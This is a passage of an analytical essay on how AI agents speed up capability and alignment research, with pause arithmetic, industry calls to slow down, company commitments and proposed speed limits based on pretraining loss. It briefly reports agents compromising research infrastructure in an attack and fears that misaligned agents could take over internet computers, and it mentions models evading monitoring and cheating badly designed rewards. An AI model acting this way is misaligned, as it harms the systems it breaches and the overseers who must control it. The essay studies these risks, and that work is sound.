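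No experiment has yet shown that using more agents improves the final decision about whether a model is safe to release. The ten-study example suggests that extra copies will add little to that decision unless their evidence becomes more independent.

These slower parts are the bottleneck for the whole field, however fast agents can search for training methods. To remove it, people would need to automate judgements that they still have trouble making themselves.

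## Whether the early phase gives alignment more time

Finnveden expected the full alignment problem to follow soon after the early phase, so he thought the phase would matter mainly if people used weaker AI to gain time or make progress on alignment. Agents have since made some progress by finding better training methods for failures that people can measure. But AI has also sped up research towards broadly superhuman AI, so alignment researchers may have less time than they would have had otherwise.

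### Two speeds and a deadline

Suppose broadly superhuman AI is T months away at the pace of research before AI began to help. If AI makes capability research a times as fast, superhuman AI arrives in T/a months. If AI also makes alignment research b times as fast, each of those months produces as much alignment work as b months used to. The total before the deadline is

b × (T/a) = bT/a

months' worth of alignment work at the old pace.

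Given METR's estimate for Anthropic, 2 is a reasonable value for a. The 24 months in the table are only an illustration. During the pause, capability research stops while alignment research continues with AI's help.

| Capability speed-up (a) | Alignment speed-up (b) | Pause | Months until superhuman AI | Months' worth of alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 1.5 | None | 12 | 18 |
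| 2 | 3 | None | 12 | 36 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 months | 18 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | None | 16 | 24 |

AI leaves alignment researchers better off only if it speeds up their work more than it speeds up capability research. If it makes alignment work 50% faster but doubles the pace of capability research, alignment researchers have half the time and get a quarter less done. A six-month pause in capability research would add nine months' worth of alignment work at the faster speed, which more than makes up the loss if they originally had less than three years. Slowing capability research to one and a half times its old pace would let them get as much done as they would have without AI.

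People can also plan for the wrong deadline. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In this example, superhuman AI would be 20 months away with a factor of 1.2. With a factor of 2, it would arrive in 12 months, before a 20-month research plan was finished.

The model leaves out how much alignment work is needed. The problem might take ten months' worth or several hundred, so the model can't show whether eighteen would be enough. It also counts every month of work equally, although later work may be more useful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting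 on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, since current models have many real failures to study.

A slow takeoff doesn't automatically give alignment researchers more time, which complicates the common view that it is safer. In a takeoff like Yudkowsky's, AI may help little with either kind of research until the decisive jump, so alignment researchers get nearly all of the 24 months. In one like Christiano's, weaker AI speeds up both kinds, and with b at 1.5 alignment researchers get only 18 months' worth of work done. The slow takeoff could still be safer, because researchers spend some of those 18 months studying systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

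The time available for alignment also depends on rivals, since any of them could reach superhuman AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. They learn from American models' outputs and from methods that American companies have already tested. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and would probably slow down somewhat too. ChinaTalk expects that limits on American companies' computing power, or on their use of AI for research, would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. If that is right, a pause in one country could gain more time than the current gap suggests.

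### Other uses for AI labour

AI can also help people slow the development of stronger AI, or survive its mistakes. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the first, AI helps build more capable AI, which helps build still more capable AI. In the second, people use safe enough AI to make the next generation safer, then use that generation to do the same. For things to go well, the second loop has to outpace the first or hold it back.

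Forecasting is one of his examples. AI could learn it relatively well because events eventually settle whether a forecast was right, and better forecasts might convince a company that its next model was too dangerous to train. AI could also help rivals agree to stop. Suppose two companies would each pause if they were sure the other had, but neither will show the other its research. An AI inspector that both trusted could read their records and report only whether either had broken the agreement. In the simple model, this would lower *a* or make a pause possible.

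AI could give alignment more time by strengthening defences. Carlsmith suggests that it could find and remove flaws in software, watch for AI systems operating without permission, and develop rapid tests for new diseases. These defences would not make a hostile AI less hostile, but they would raise the level of ability it needs to do serious damage. AI would then become dangerous later, even if research continued at the same speed.

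The best time for this is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to help enormously but not yet capable enough to overpower humanity, given the precautions people take. Pausing capability research is most useful then. By the simple formula, a six-month pause adds six months' worth of alignment work if it comes before AI can help, but 18 months' worth if it comes when AI makes alignment research three times as fast.

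Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people should wait until the last moment to slow down. An earlier slowdown could give governments practice and make the next one easier, and others would have good reason to doubt a company that races ahead and promises to slow down just in time. The period when AI can help a great deal but can't yet take over might also be too short to use, or might not exist.

He also worries that AI will become good at capability research before it becomes good at safety research. Suppose AI doubles the speed of capability research for the first half of the 24 months' progress and quadruples it for the second, so that the first half takes six months and the second takes three. If AI doesn't help alignment research during the first six months but triples its speed during the last three, researchers complete 6 + 9 = 15 months' worth of work. If AI had tripled their speed from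 the start, they would have completed 27 months' worth.

By Carlsmith's account, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought as of early 2024 that humanity should enhance its own intelligence before trying to solve alignment. That would probably require a long worldwide pause. On their view, a six-month pause would be nearly worthless, however much AI labour went into it.

Weaker AI also gives people reasons to hurry. A company that earns billions from agents can spend it on training stronger ones, and its rivals have to keep up or lose customers. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was promoting a $30 trillion market to investors while its chief executive called for restraint. Governments may also be less able to respond if AI causes mass unemployment or a wave of hacking just when they need to negotiate. Carlsmith accepts that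 a fast, disruptive transition could weaken institutions like this. The events of 2026 are weak evidence on that point, because AI has so far caused little unemployment, but they are better evidence on whether companies slow down after a frightening incident.

### Two weeks at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July led OpenAI to stop some training. On July 20, after finding that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release, while other research continued. Until August 6, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models, OpenAI's strongest, went to testing the new safety and security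 measures.

This is good evidence that an incident with weaker AI can direct effort towards safety, but much weaker evidence that such incidents gain a lot of time. OpenAI stopped only part of its capability research for the two weeks. Even if it had stopped all of it, and AI made alignment research 50% faster, the company would have gained about three weeks' worth of alignment work.

A second restriction showed how easily a company can work around a limit. On August 7, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research systems because of early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the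 chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI concludes that when new controls keep researchers from using computing power as planned, they will find other uses for it. The effect on safety depends on those uses. If researchers run alignment experiments instead, the restriction both slows AI development and adds to alignment research. But if they train a slightly weaker model, the company's progress may slow only a little. OpenAI says the change partly moved computing power to training and experiments on other models, and it did not measure how much this slowed the growth of AI's abilities. It began to release GPT-6 Astra in early September.

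### Who called for a slowdown

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. They wanted the option to slow down because each company and country was under pressure not to do so alone, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

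Pachocki went further in a September essay, "An Alien Mind". He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted governments to make the companies' voluntary safety policies compulsory and outside auditors to enforce them.

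The same essay includes Pachocki's view that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular, and a company could use it to justify almost any pace. The argument makes more sense if the company uses its existing models for defence before it trains the next ones, as Carlsmith's sweet spot requires.

On September 12, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group could take over computers across the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits,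 and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and made one specific promise, to let in evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed towards the right path and linked it to his own plan for a standards body. That body would test leading models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

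Amodei refused to support a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits are great and he thinks companies can build AI safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that US Representative Greg Casar wants more than pacing and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI. Some safety experts also think Amodei's proposals would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, according to the same article.

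Others objected to who was proposing the limits. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, especially under a plan from the company that was winning the race. TheWrap reports a complaint that the proposed rules could protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. These critics have good reason to be suspicious, but a company's motives don't determine whether its proposed limit would work. Outsiders can judge that better by looking at what the limit requires the company to do and whether anyone can check that the company does it.

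### What the companies have promised

Anthropic has made the most specific commitments. It postponed pretraining (the first and usually longest stage of training) for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 employees from its main capability teams to alignment and safety, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company will now wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research to make future models more capable.

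Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. The company had already told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. It kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably moved the run, since a false statement in a prospectus would have legal consequences. But moving one run doesn't show that the company's progress slowed by six weeks, because its staff can still improve existing models and prepare for the next one.

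The 14-day wait probably has a small effect at present. If a new model would make capability research 10% faster than the previous model does, then in 14 days with the older model, researchers do work that would take about 12.7 days with the new one. The wait therefore delays them by a little more than a day. If the new model would double their speed, the wait delays them by a week.

Amodei wants a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, to prevent AI from building its own successors without people in control. Under the same assumption of a 10% gain, a 90-day wait would delay progress by about eight days, but if AI doubled the pace of research, the delay would be 45 days. The rule would therefore slow research most when AI was improving fastest.

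Anthropic's staff can use the new model for alignment and security work during the wait, so in the simple model, b can rise before a. This is sensible, although Tech Trenches points out that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety. Someone could use a new model to study why agents fail at long tasks, call the project a safety study, and then use the findings to build more capable agents.

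Outside evaluators could check such decisions. Anthropic has begun working with them, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with AI companies, recommends similar steps. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs aren't providing the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Giving evaluators full access could make a later slowdown easier to enforce, but it doesn't require a company to train its models more slowly.

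The only published figures that show a slowdown are OpenAI's from July and August, and they cover computing power for certain training work. METR found faster progress at Anthropic during the months when Amodei made his first appeal. METR finished its assessment on October 29, too early to show whether the delayed training run or the 14-day wait made any difference.

### What a speed limit would measure

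To slow AI by agreement, companies need a way to tell how capable a model is. In November, Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to pass a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI.

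Unlike a fixed delay, this proposal keeps the limit in place for longer if monitoring improves more slowly than expected. That is an important advantage, because nobody has to predict the speed of alignment research. But somebody has to judge honestly whether monitoring has improved enough, and the limit has to apply to whatever makes models more dangerous.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own figures on December 4, welcomes shared measurements but doubts that loss alone is enough. Loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more useful without improving its prediction of ordinary text. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on an index of AI ability rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

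OpenAI's models show an even bigger difference. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss (about 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

These figures also make Anthropic's six-week delay harder to interpret. The company postponed pretraining, but its own models show that ability can improve substantially without any change in pretraining loss. The delay would have slowed progress more if Anthropic had also limited reinforcement learning.

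A limit on loss could even make models less safe, because it would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan would therefore combine several measures, including ability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. He also favours outside auditors and a wait before developers use a new model to build its successor. A limit on the amount of computing used for training would also miss many models. A limit of 10²⁶ operations, for example, would not have stopped most of the Claude models released in 2026.

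### Nobody has measured b

The companies have published far more about the speed of capability research than about the speed of alignment research, and no published source measures how much faster alignment research has become. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI leads, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI counts agents across its whole research organisation, and METR's study was about improvements in capability.

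The experiments in which agents outperformed people at finding training methods compared results on chosen problems, which make up only part of alignment research, so they don't show how much faster the whole field would become. If agents did their share of the research ten times as fast as people and the rest didn't speed up, then by the bottleneck formula they would have to take over 37% of the work to make the whole field 1.5 times as fast, and 56% to make it twice as fast.

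The value of b is probably above 1, since alignment researchers can use the same coding agents as their colleagues. There is less reason to think it exceeds a. Both groups write code and run experiments, but alignment researchers more often have to answer questions that no test can settle. If b is lower than a, the early phase has so far left alignment with less time than it would otherwise have had. Companies can make up for this with more people and chips as well as better agents, so Anthropic's transfer of staff may matter more than its six-week delay.

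A company could estimate b by randomly assigning alignment projects to teams using either its newest model or one from a year earlier, and timing how long each team takes to produce work that independent reviewers accept. Every team would have AI, which would avoid the problem METR had with programmers who refused to work without it. The experiment would measure the gain from a year of model improvement, not the whole effect of AI, and only on projects whose success the reviewers could recognise.
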